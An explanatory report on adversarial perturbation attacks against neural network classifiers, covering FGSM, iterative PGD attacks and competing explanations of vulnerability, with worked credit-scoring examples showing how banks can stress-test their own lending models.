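# Adversarial perturbation attacks on neural network classifiers and their use in validating financial models

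## Classifiers, small input changes and model validation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacks covered here target classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", a card payment "fraud" or "legitimate", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". Researchers first developed these attacks against spam filters and image networks, but they also work on the models that lenders use, and a bank can run them against its own models to find out how easily those models fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the best-known method, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which finds a perturbation with a single gradient calculation.

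### From a loan application to a decision

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses 396,030 loans from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with lenders online. Each loan is a record, a row of entries called features, such as annual income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance owed on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of the card limit in use (revolving utilisation) and the purpose of the loan. Each record also has a label, either "fully paid" or "charged off", the lender's term for a debt it has written off.

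Incomes are in the tens of thousands of dollars and utilisation is in the tens of percent, so modellers rescale the features first, often by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Annual income in the Lending Club data has a mean of 74,203 dollars and a standard deviation of 61,638, so an income of 61,900 dollars becomes −0.2. Revolving utilisation has a mean of 53.79% and a standard deviation of 24.45 points, so 66% becomes 0.5.

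The scaled numbers then enter the network's first layer. Each unit in the layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple curved or bent function. The results feed the next layer. The network that Niewzwaag and colleagues built has three such layers of 150 units. At the end comes one number, the logit *z*, which the sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

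score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the score is the model's estimate of the probability that the borrower will repay in full. To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold and approves applications that score at or above it. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, assigns a cost to each kind of mistake, tries a range of thresholds on real records, and keeps the one with the lowest cost. A lender that loses much more on a default than on turning away a good customer will therefore require a high probability of repayment.

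The arithmetic is easier to follow with two features and no hidden layers, which is logistic regression, the traditional credit-scoring model. Take these invented weights, with both features in scaled units:

z = 1.38 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × utilisation

The applicant with 61,900 dollars and 66% utilisation gets z = 1.38 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 1.08, which gives a score of 0.746. If the threshold is 0.75, the lender refuses the loan.

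### Loss and the input gradient

Suppose the refusal was right: this is an old record, and the borrower defaulted. An attacker wants the model to get it wrong, and needs a measure of how wrong it is. The loss does this job. It is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the true label. Niewzwaag and colleagues and Baviskar both use the cross-entropy loss. With *p* for the score and *y* for the label (1 for fully paid, 0 for charged off), it is

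L = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

For any one record, one of the two terms is zero. The defaulter has y = 0, so the loss is −ln(1 − 0.746), or about 1.37. A score of 0.05 would have given a loss of 0.05, and a score of 0.99 a loss of 4.6.

The input gradient, ∇ₓL = (∂L/∂x₁, ∂L/∂x₂, …), is the rate at which the loss changes as each input feature changes. For logistic regression, each component is (p − y) times the feature's weight, so the defaulter's input gradient is 0.373 for income and −0.299 for utilisation. The signs show that raising income or lowering utilisation increases the loss, which for a defaulter means a better score. An attacker changes the record in these directions while the model's weights stay fixed. Training uses the same calculus to lower the loss by adjusting the weights on a fixed set of records.

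If each feature moves by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss, the estimated increase from the gradient is 0.05 × 0.373 + 0.05 × 0.299, or 0.034. The full calculation gives the same increase to three decimal places.

| | Original record | After the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income (dollars) | 61,900 | 65,000 |
| Revolving utilisation | 66.0% | 64.8% |
| Score | 0.746 | 0.755 |
| Loss | 1.372 | 1.406 |
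| Decision at threshold 0.75 | refuse | approve |

The decision flips only because this applicant's score was close to the threshold. The same change would have improved a score of 0.60 by a similarly small amount, and that applicant would still have been refused a loan.

In a network with hidden layers the gradient takes more work, but the chain rule of calculus delivers it exactly. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the rate at which the score *g* changes with feature *i* is

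∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

where δₖ is the output of hidden unit *k*, vₖᵢ the weight from the feature into that unit, and wₖ the weight from the unit to the output. Each term in the sum follows one route from the feature to the score. Multiplying by the rate at which the loss changes with the score turns this into the input gradient. The factor g(1 − g) matters in practice: it shrinks towards zero when the score is close to 0 or 1, so a very confident network can have a score surface that is almost flat.

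### How small is small

A norm measures the size of a change, and two are in common use. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation in the table, (0.05, −0.05), has an L∞ norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 0.071. A change to income alone, (0.07, 0), has a norm of 0.07 on both measures. An L∞ limit of 0.05 therefore allows only the first change, while an L2 limit of 0.07 allows only the second, though the first exceeds that limit only slightly.

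An L∞ limit caps the change to each feature but lets an attacker change every feature at once, so the L2 distance it permits grows with the number of features. For a record with 100 features, a limit of 0.05 permits an L2 distance of up to 0.5.

The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make, usually per feature and in scaled units: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where *x* is the original record and *x′* the altered one. Baviskar sets ε at 0.05 after scaling by standard deviations. With the standard deviations in the Lending Club data, that would be about 3,080 dollars of annual income, 1,030 dollars of revolving balance or 1.2 points of utilisation, which is close to what generous rounding could produce. Niewzwaag and colleagues set ε at 0.1 after scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, so the attack may change a feature by a tenth of its whole range. If utilisation runs from roughly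 0 to 100% once extreme values are removed, that is ten points, compared with 1.2 for Baviskar, even though ε is only twice as large. Budgets from different studies can be compared only after converting them back to dollars and percentages.

Norms are also a poorer guide to whether a change matters in tabular records than in images. A tiny change to every pixel in a picture of a cat leaves it looking like a cat. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out that switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters one feature but describes a different risk, so a refusal would then be correct.

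### The discoveries of 2013

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the research to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's wording could get it past a linear spam filter and leave it readable. Many researchers later hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had some evidence for this, because the most aggressive attack they could think of against a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files.

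*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, uses the gradient of a classifier's score, rather than guesswork, to choose changes to a malicious file. The attack repeatedly changes the file in the direction that lowers the score fastest, staying within a set distance of the original. The researchers tested it on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by how often it contained each of about 100 keywords. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, because their scores were so flat around many of the malicious files that the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled each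 file towards the harmless ones, evasion rates rose.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the same result while trying to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in the L2 norm, that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes they found were too faint to see. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of altered photographs "ostrich", and they named such inputs "adversarial examples".

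In a test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of around 0.06, chosen to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero. A model can therefore tolerate large random errors in its inputs and still fail when a tiny error pushes it towards a wrong answer, so adding random noise to loan records is a poor substitute for testing the model with adversarial changes.

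Those networks are long obsolete, but the weakness persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a theoretical study of the family that AlexNet belongs to, and its title states its conclusion. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still describes defence as an unsolved challenge. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke.

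### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The result of an attack depends on what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. These assumptions are called the threat model.

An attacker can try to cause any misclassification (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Even with two classes, where each record has only one wrong answer, this choice determines which records the tester attacks. Baviskar's attack is untargeted. It raises the loss on every record, so it pushes defaulters towards approval and good borrowers towards refusal. No applicant has a motive to cause their own refusal, so a fall in accuracy under an untargeted attack partly reflects errors that applicants would not try to cause. Niewzwaag and colleagues instead push charged-off loans towards "fully paid", which is much closer to what a dishonest borrower would try.

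Attacks also differ in how they use the budget. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that works. Biggio and colleagues fixed the largest permitted change and moved the score as far as possible within that limit, because an example that barely crosses the threshold fails if someone moves the threshold slightly. The smallest change shows how sensitive a model is, but for judging security, Biggio and Roli prefer a fixed budget, raised in steps to see how fast performance falls.

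Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has its parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs, either a score or the bare decision, and has to learn about the model by submitting inputs. NIST uses "grey-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the type of model but not its weights. Baviskar assumes white-box access and names the likely attackers as customers gaming scorecards, fraudsters and people probing a scoring service. These two choices are hard to reconcile, since hardly any loan applicant has the lender's weights. The usual defence of the white-box assumption is that it tests the worst case. That makes it a reasonable bound on what a less informed attacker could do, but not a reasonable forecast of what applicants will do.

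The last part is what the attacker can alter. The budget limits how far each feature may move, and a separate list sets which features may move at all. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their gradient attacks change only annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance and revolving utilisation. How much control an applicant has over even these four depends on what the lender checks, since the lender can often get a card balance from a credit bureau without asking the borrower.

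These attacks target a finished model. NIST calls them evasion attacks and separates them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model learns the wrong thing. Poisoning requires access to a different part of the bank and calls for different checks. The tests described below are all evasion tests.

### Why a bank would attack its own model

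A model validator checks whether a model works as intended and where it fails. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, describe validation as a search for the root causes of failure, with an estimate of what each would cost the business. It covers the data, the design, the results and the model's behaviour in use. Validators need enough independence to judge colleagues' work objectively, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) includes under "effective challenge". Much of the routine testing compares a model's scores with what happened to past borrowers. Most of those borrowers filled in their forms without knowing how this model would score their answers, so a model can do well on their records and still be easy to game. Validators can attack the model before release to look for that weakness before a fraudster does. The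 validator of an in-house model also has the model file, which outsiders rarely get, and with a neural network that is enough to compute the input gradient for every record in the test set.

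## The Fast Gradient Sign Method, step by step

The input gradient gives the direction to move each feature, but not how far. FGSM moves every feature as far as the budget, ε, allows. In the earlier example, an FGSM step with ε = 0.05 shifted the defaulter's income and utilisation by 0.05 each. We still need to explain why that step does more damage than any other change within the budget.

### Deriving the step

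Goodfellow and colleagues replace the loss with a straight-line approximation around the original record. With gᵢ for the input gradient of feature *i* and δᵢ for the change to that feature,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker cannot alter L(x), so the task is to make the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. An L∞ budget makes this easy. Moving one feature uses up none of the allowance for another, so the attacker can maximise each product separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, and it comes from a full step up where the gradient is positive and a full step down where it is negative. For the whole record this gives

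x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

and the estimated increase in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The sign function returns +1, −1 or, for a gradient of exactly zero, 0. A feature with a tiny gradient therefore moves just as far as one with a huge gradient. That looks wasteful, but under an L∞ budget there is nothing else to spend the allowance on.

An L2 budget is instead shared across all the features, so the best step is ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which moves each feature in proportion to its gradient. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists this as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove a general rule that covers both cases. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times a norm of the gradient, which is the sum of absolute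 values for an L∞ budget and the straight-line length for an L2 budget.

FGSM needs one forward pass through the network to get the score and one backward pass to get the gradient. The attack Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 had to solve an optimisation problem for every image.

The gradient calculation must include any preprocessing the model applies to its inputs. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) makes this point about normalising and resizing images. In a credit model, the usual mistake involves the scaling step. If the model file accepts income in dollars and standardises it internally, the gradient keeps the same sign, because dividing by a standard deviation cannot change a sign. But a step of ε = 0.1 then changes the applicant's income by ten cents instead of about 6,000 dollars, so the model will appear more robust than it is.

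The straight-line approximation is reliable only near the original record. If the loss function is curved within the perturbation budget, a single step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

### Aiming at a particular class

To push an input towards a chosen class *t*, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the true one:

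x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes the method as one step of gradient descent under two limits, the perturbation budget and the valid range of the inputs. The second limit also applies to loan data, so a step that would take utilisation below zero has to stop at zero.

With two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are the same. If *z* is the logit and *p* the score, the input gradient is (p − 1)∇z for label 1 and p∇z for label 0. Since *p* lies between 0 and 1, these gradients have opposite signs, so subtracting the sign of one is the same as adding the sign of the other.

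The untargeted and targeted versions differ when a model chooses among several classes, such as seven credit grades. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tests two kinds of target, a random class and the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. According to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), targeting the least likely class produces more interesting mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. An untargeted attack on a grading model may move a borrower only into the next grade, which can cost the lender little. A targeted attack can try to move the worst borrowers into the best grade.

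### When the step is exactly optimal

For a linear model, FGSM is the most damaging change the budget allows, with no approximation involved. Take a logit z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and a record whose true label is 1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which falls whenever *z* rises, so raising the loss as far as possible means lowering *z* as far as possible. Feature *i* changes the logit by wᵢδᵢ, and with |δᵢ| ≤ ε that contribution cannot go below −ε|wᵢ|. No permitted change can therefore take the logit lower than

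z − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An attacker reaches this limit by setting every δᵢ to −ε · sign(wᵢ). FGSM does this because the input gradient is (p − 1)wᵢ and p − 1 is negative. For label 0, the signs reverse and the logit rises by the same amount. The loss is a curved function of *z*, but it always slopes in the same direction, so the curvature does not affect which perturbation is best.

The score *p* affects the size of the gradient but not its signs, so every defaulter gets the same perturbation and every defaulter's logit moves by the same amount. For a logistic regression scorecard, that amount is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A validator can find the decisions that would flip by looking for defaulters whose logits lie within that distance of the threshold.

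### A loan that changes sides

This example uses a default model, so label 1 now means default and a high score counts against the applicant. The lender declines any loan with a score of 0.5 or above, which is the same as a logit of zero or above. The applicant's logit is 0.20, the score is 0.550, and the lender declines. The true label is default, so the decision was right. With ε = 0.1 and p − 1 = −0.450, FGSM gives:

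| Feature (standardised) | Weight | Input gradient | FGSM step | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.8 | +0.360 | +0.1 | −0.08 |
| Card utilisation | +1.2 | −0.540 | −0.1 | −0.12 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.6 | −0.270 | −0.1 | −0.06 |
| Open accounts | +0.4 | −0.180 | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| Total | | | | −0.30 |

The logit falls from 0.20 to −0.10, the score falls to 0.475, and the lender approves a loan that will default. The absolute weights add up to 3.0, so a step of 0.1 changes the logit by 0.30, as shown in the bottom row. The loss rises by 0.146, from 0.598 to 0.744, compared with a straight-line estimate of 0.135. In the Lending Club data, a tenth of a standard deviation is about 6,160 dollars for income and 2.4 percentage points for utilisation. The number of open accounts must be a whole number, so reducing it by a tenth of a standard deviation may produce a record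 that could not exist.

The attack succeeds for any declined defaulter with a score below 0.574, the score at a logit of 0.30.

An L2 step of the same straight-line length, 0.2, would do slightly better. It would lower utilisation by 0.149 and open accounts by only 0.050, and the logit would fall by 0.32.

### Why random noise usually misses

Suppose someone moves each of the four features by 0.1 and picks each direction by coin toss. There are 16 possible patterns, and the model approves the loan only if the logit falls by more than 0.20. The FGSM pattern lowers it by 0.30. Reversing the direction for open accounts alone reduces the fall by 0.08 to 0.22, which gives a score of 0.495, just low enough for approval. Reversing the direction for the debt-to-income ratio alone reduces the fall by 0.12 to 0.18, and the resulting score of 0.505 is too high. Every other pattern leaves an even higher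 score. Only two of the 16 patterns flip the decision, so randomly chosen directions fail seven times out of eight.

Ordinary noise is weaker still, because it rarely changes the inputs by the full amount allowed. If each change is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1, only about 1.1% of draws flip this decision. A validator who ran a hundred noisy copies of the application and saw one approval might reasonably call the model stable.

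FGSM's advantage over random noise grows with the number of features. Let *m* be the average absolute weight and *n* the number of features. FGSM shifts the logit by εmn, because every feature's change moves it in the same direction. With random signs, the changes largely cancel, so the average shift is zero and the typical shift is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), or about εm√n when the weights are of similar size. The attack is then about √n times as strong as the noise, or twice as strong with four features and 28 times as strong with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

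Goodfellow and colleagues used the εmn formula to argue that many tiny changes can add up to one large one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the formula to account for weights getting smaller as the number of inputs, *n*, grows. Standard practice starts each unit's weights at a size proportional to 1/√n to keep signals from growing or shrinking too much between layers, so the attack's effect grows with √n instead of *n*. They prove this for a broad family of untrained networks. To test it in trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Gradients grew roughly as √n and the networks became easier to attack, although accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Stronger regularisation during training reduced this growth.

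The table shows how much this matters when ε is 0.1, starting from a linear model with 30 inputs and an average weight of 0.2.

| Inputs | Attack, weights stay at 0.2 | Noise, weights stay at 0.2 | Attack, weights shrink as 1/√n | Noise, weights shrink as 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (a credit model) | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 15.7 | 0.56 | 3.1 | 0.11 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 photograph) | 61.4 | 1.11 | 6.1 | 0.11 |

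All four results columns show shifts in the logit. Even on the smaller estimate, an attack on a photograph-sized input can lower a score from 0.99 to below 0.5, but in the credit model it can push only scores up to about 0.65 below 0.5.

### The 2014 experiments

Real networks are not linear, so it was unclear whether FGSM would work on them. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

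| Model | Data | ε | Error rate after FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax (logistic regression for many classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

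The logistic regression got only 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions, so they are piecewise linear. An RBF unit is highly nonlinear because it responds only to inputs close to a stored centre. The RBF network was the only one whose confidence fell sharply when it was wrong.

These budgets are large. MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1 and most are near one end or the other, so a change of 0.25 is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 pixels had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so ε = 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, twice the budget in the loan example. In the best-known picture from the work, a much smaller ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".

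The researchers also tested two other explanations for the errors. If each network made its own mistakes, averaging several networks should cancel them out, but an average of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits. If networks were vulnerable because they learned only to tell classes apart, a model that also learned what digits look like should resist the attack, but the one they tested misclassified 97.5% of the altered digits.

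These models are all outdated, but the method is still in use. Zarras et al. included FGSM among the attacks they ran on five image networks and found that simpler designs sometimes resisted attack better than complex ones. Defended models have improved considerably since 2014. In *Adversarial Attacks on ML Models*, a lecture for finance students, Osterrieder (2026) puts the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at around 71% for a budget of 8/255, or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

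### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence for the linearity explanation, since FGSM's success alone does not prove it. When they gradually increased ε along the FGSM direction, the logits moved in nearly straight segments and the wrong answer held over a wide range of ε, which would be odd if adversarial examples occurred only in rare pockets. They also gave digits altered to fool a maxout network to other models. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. This fits the idea that the networks all resemble one underlying linear classifier, but the nonlinear RBF network's agreement was also well above chance, so linearity cannot be the full explanation.

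*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the assumption behind the linear explanation. For networks made of linear pieces, it computes exactly where the slope changes along the line from an image to its FGSM version. This line crosses many pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

That conclusion is too strong for small budgets. A function with many bends can still be nearly linear if the bends are slight, and counting them doesn't measure how sharp they are. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several different ways and attacked them with PGD, which does not depend on the loss being linear. Whichever training method they used, vulnerability followed the average size of the input gradient almost exactly. Their budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, a fiftieth of the 0.25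 used on MNIST in 2014. Within a budget that small, the gradient at the starting point accounts for most of the damage, but it may well not at 0.25.

The linear account also doesn't explain why training should produce large gradients in directions that look irrelevant to people. It implies only that a model with large gradients is easy to attack, and measuring how close a model is to linear can't supply the missing explanation. Most later explanations are attempts to do so.

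### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these directions are relevant after all. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, including things that are easy to disturb. They call any function of the input a feature, but this report calls it a pattern because a feature in a loan record is a column. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a pattern *f* is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows. Their argument concerns patterns that are useful but not robustly useful.

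An invented credit example shows how such a pattern arises. Suppose utilisation averages +0.5 among defaulters and −0.5 among good borrowers, while card balance averages +0.3 and −0.3. Both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and their correlation there is 0.9 because people with high balances tend to have high utilisation. The groups are the same size and follow normal distributions. The best possible classifier is a logistic regression with a weight of +2.42 on utilisation and −1.58 on balance. Balance gets a negative weight, even though defaulters have higher balances, because the difference between the two features helps separate the groups. That difference averages +0.2 among defaulters and −0.2 among good borrowers, and it varies little within each group.

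FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowers a defaulter's utilisation by 0.1 and raises the balance by 0.1. This reduces the difference between the two by 0.2, to an average of zero, and any larger ε gives the average difference the wrong sign. Utilisation alone still averages +0.4 among defaulters after the attack. The attack would move the logit of a model that used only utilisation by 0.10, compared with 0.40 for the model that uses both features. The utilisation-only model would also be less accurate, at 69.1% against 72.8%. In a related result for normally distributed data and an L2 attacker, Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

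Their main experiment tested whether the fragile patterns in photographs are predictive. They took CIFAR-10 training images, altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, many of the new labels look wrong, such as "ship" on a clear picture of a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, all images of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible content would learn the wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The network could have learned this only from the perturbations, so they must contain something that also predicts the class in ordinary photographs.

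*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an exchange in the online journal *Distill* in which even initially sceptical researchers replicated and extended the experiment's findings. The interpretation of these findings is less settled. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some built by Preetum Nakkiran that use no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness under only one kind of training, with labelled examples. It proposes that a pattern should count as truly useful only if it also helps under other kinds of training, and concludes that the fragile patterns are not real features in that sense. The objection matters little for a lender, since credit models learn from labelled examples.

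### Too many concepts in too few dimensions

A newer explanation for why these attacks work is superposition. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more concepts than that must let their directions overlap. This works well when only a few concepts are active at a time, but the overlaps cause interference. In the simplest case, three concepts share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and activating one at strength 1 lowers the reading for each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can therefore suppress a concept indirectly, by slightly activating its neighbours.

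Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small linear networks that identified which of several classes had the most evidence. Because they knew the rule that set the true answer, they could check that an attack had changed the network's output without changing the true answer. They used a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, which made the classes' representations overlap, and calculated the ideal perturbation from those overlaps. The perturbations that PGD found matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

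That last result is a problem for the linear explanation, since the networks were equally linear in both cases. Stevinson and colleagues see their account as a refinement in which linearity lets an attacker use the gradient and the overlaps determine which directions are dangerous. The correlation between the overlaps and the attacks also appeared in image classifiers, but it weakened as the layer widened. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 with ten. Weight decay, a routine form of regularisation, restored the correlation by making the network use fewer dimensions than it had.

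Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks that packed up to 100 concepts into 20 units, tighter packing went with greater vulnerability, and training on attacked inputs reduced the packing. For ResNet18, a real image network, they had only indirect measures. By one of these, a PGD attack activated 2.8 times as many concepts as a clean image in the last stage of the network, while FGSM activated only 2% more. FGSM's single step seems to make little use of overlaps between concepts deep in the network.

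Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against this explanation. If superposition causes the weakness, networks trained to resist attacks should have less superposition. The estimated number of concepts fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks, but in two-class tasks it rose, at most doubling, even though the networks had become more robust. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks or whether vulnerability requires it. Logistic regression shows that some classifiers are vulnerable without it, since the model has no hidden layer in which concepts could overlap and still approved the defaulter.

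### What to expect from thirty inputs

The experiments behind all three explanations used images or artificial data, so their predictions for credit models are extrapolations.

If the linear explanation holds, a model with 30 inputs should be much harder to attack than an image network, and its failures should cluster near the threshold. With an average weight of 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the logit moves by at most 0.60. If the attacker can change only four of the 30 features, the maximum shift drops to about 0.08. For a neural network, the average sum of absolute input gradients replaces the sum of the weights. If the model flips many applicants far from the threshold, either some gradients are unusually large or the loss curves sharply.

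If the model is vulnerable because it relies on fragile patterns, the number of inputs matters less than how strongly they are correlated, and credit data contains many near-duplicates such as balances, limits and utilisation. A perturbation that pushes two closely related columns in opposite directions would be a sign of this problem. Dropping one of the columns should make the model more robust but somewhat less accurate. Models at other lenders with similar customers would probably have learned the same patterns, so an attack developed against one lender's model should often work on another's. A larger training set would not help, because the patterns really exist in the data.

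Superposition predicts the least trouble. A default model has only two classes, and the network that Niewzwaag and colleagues built has 150 units in each layer, so there is plenty of room at the output. Packing concepts into shared units also works best when most concepts are absent from most inputs, but every applicant has an income and a debt ratio. Rare flags, such as a past bankruptcy or an unusual loan purpose, are most likely to overlap, and a very narrow layer or heavy weight decay would raise the risk.

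A validator can tell the last two explanations apart by retraining the model with wider layers and attacking it again with the same perturbation limit. Wider layers should reduce crowding, but a fragile pattern in the data would remain just as useful to the model.

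## Repeated-step attacks and tests that are too weak

Attacking a model before and after retraining is informative only if the attack finds a change close to the worst one the perturbation budget allows. FGSM finds the worst change for a linear model but can fall far short of it when the loss surface is curved.

### When one step overshoots

Take a default model like the one in the earlier loan example, where the lender declines any applicant with a logit of zero or above. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to two features, in standard deviations, with ε = 0.1. Suppose that around one defaulter's record the logit is

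z = 0.15 − 2a − b + 5 · max(0, a − 0.05)

The last term is a rectified linear unit, a standard building block of neural networks. It adds nothing until *a* reaches 0.05 and then rises steeply. At the original record, raising either feature lowers the logit, so FGSM raises both by 0.1. The first half of the increase in *a* lowers the logit, but the second half raises it by more. The logit ends at 0.10 and the lender still declines the loan.

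An attack that moves each feature by 0.02 at a time, and recalculates the slope after every move, does better:

| Step | a | b | Logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | decline |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | decline |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | decline |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | decline |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.01 | approve |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.02 | approve |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.03 | approve |
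| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | decline |

After step 3 the slope for *a* has changed sign, so the attack reverses direction on *a*. At step 6 the attack would have raised *b* to 0.12, which is over budget, so it sets *b* back to 0.10. From then on *a* alternates between 0.04 and 0.06. It never lands on 0.05, where the logit would reach its lowest possible value of −0.05.

### The basic iterative method and PGD

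The general rule for this kind of attack is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the record back inside the budget. Under an L∞ budget the projection treats each feature separately and clips it to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Under an L2 budget it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. A second clip keeps each feature within its valid range.

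The basic iterative method (BIM) starts at the original record, while projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts at a random point inside the budget. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular models, treats BIM as PGD without the random start. The random start helps because the path from the original record may lead to a minor peak in the loss while a higher one lies elsewhere. A tester can run PGD from several starting points and keep the worst result.

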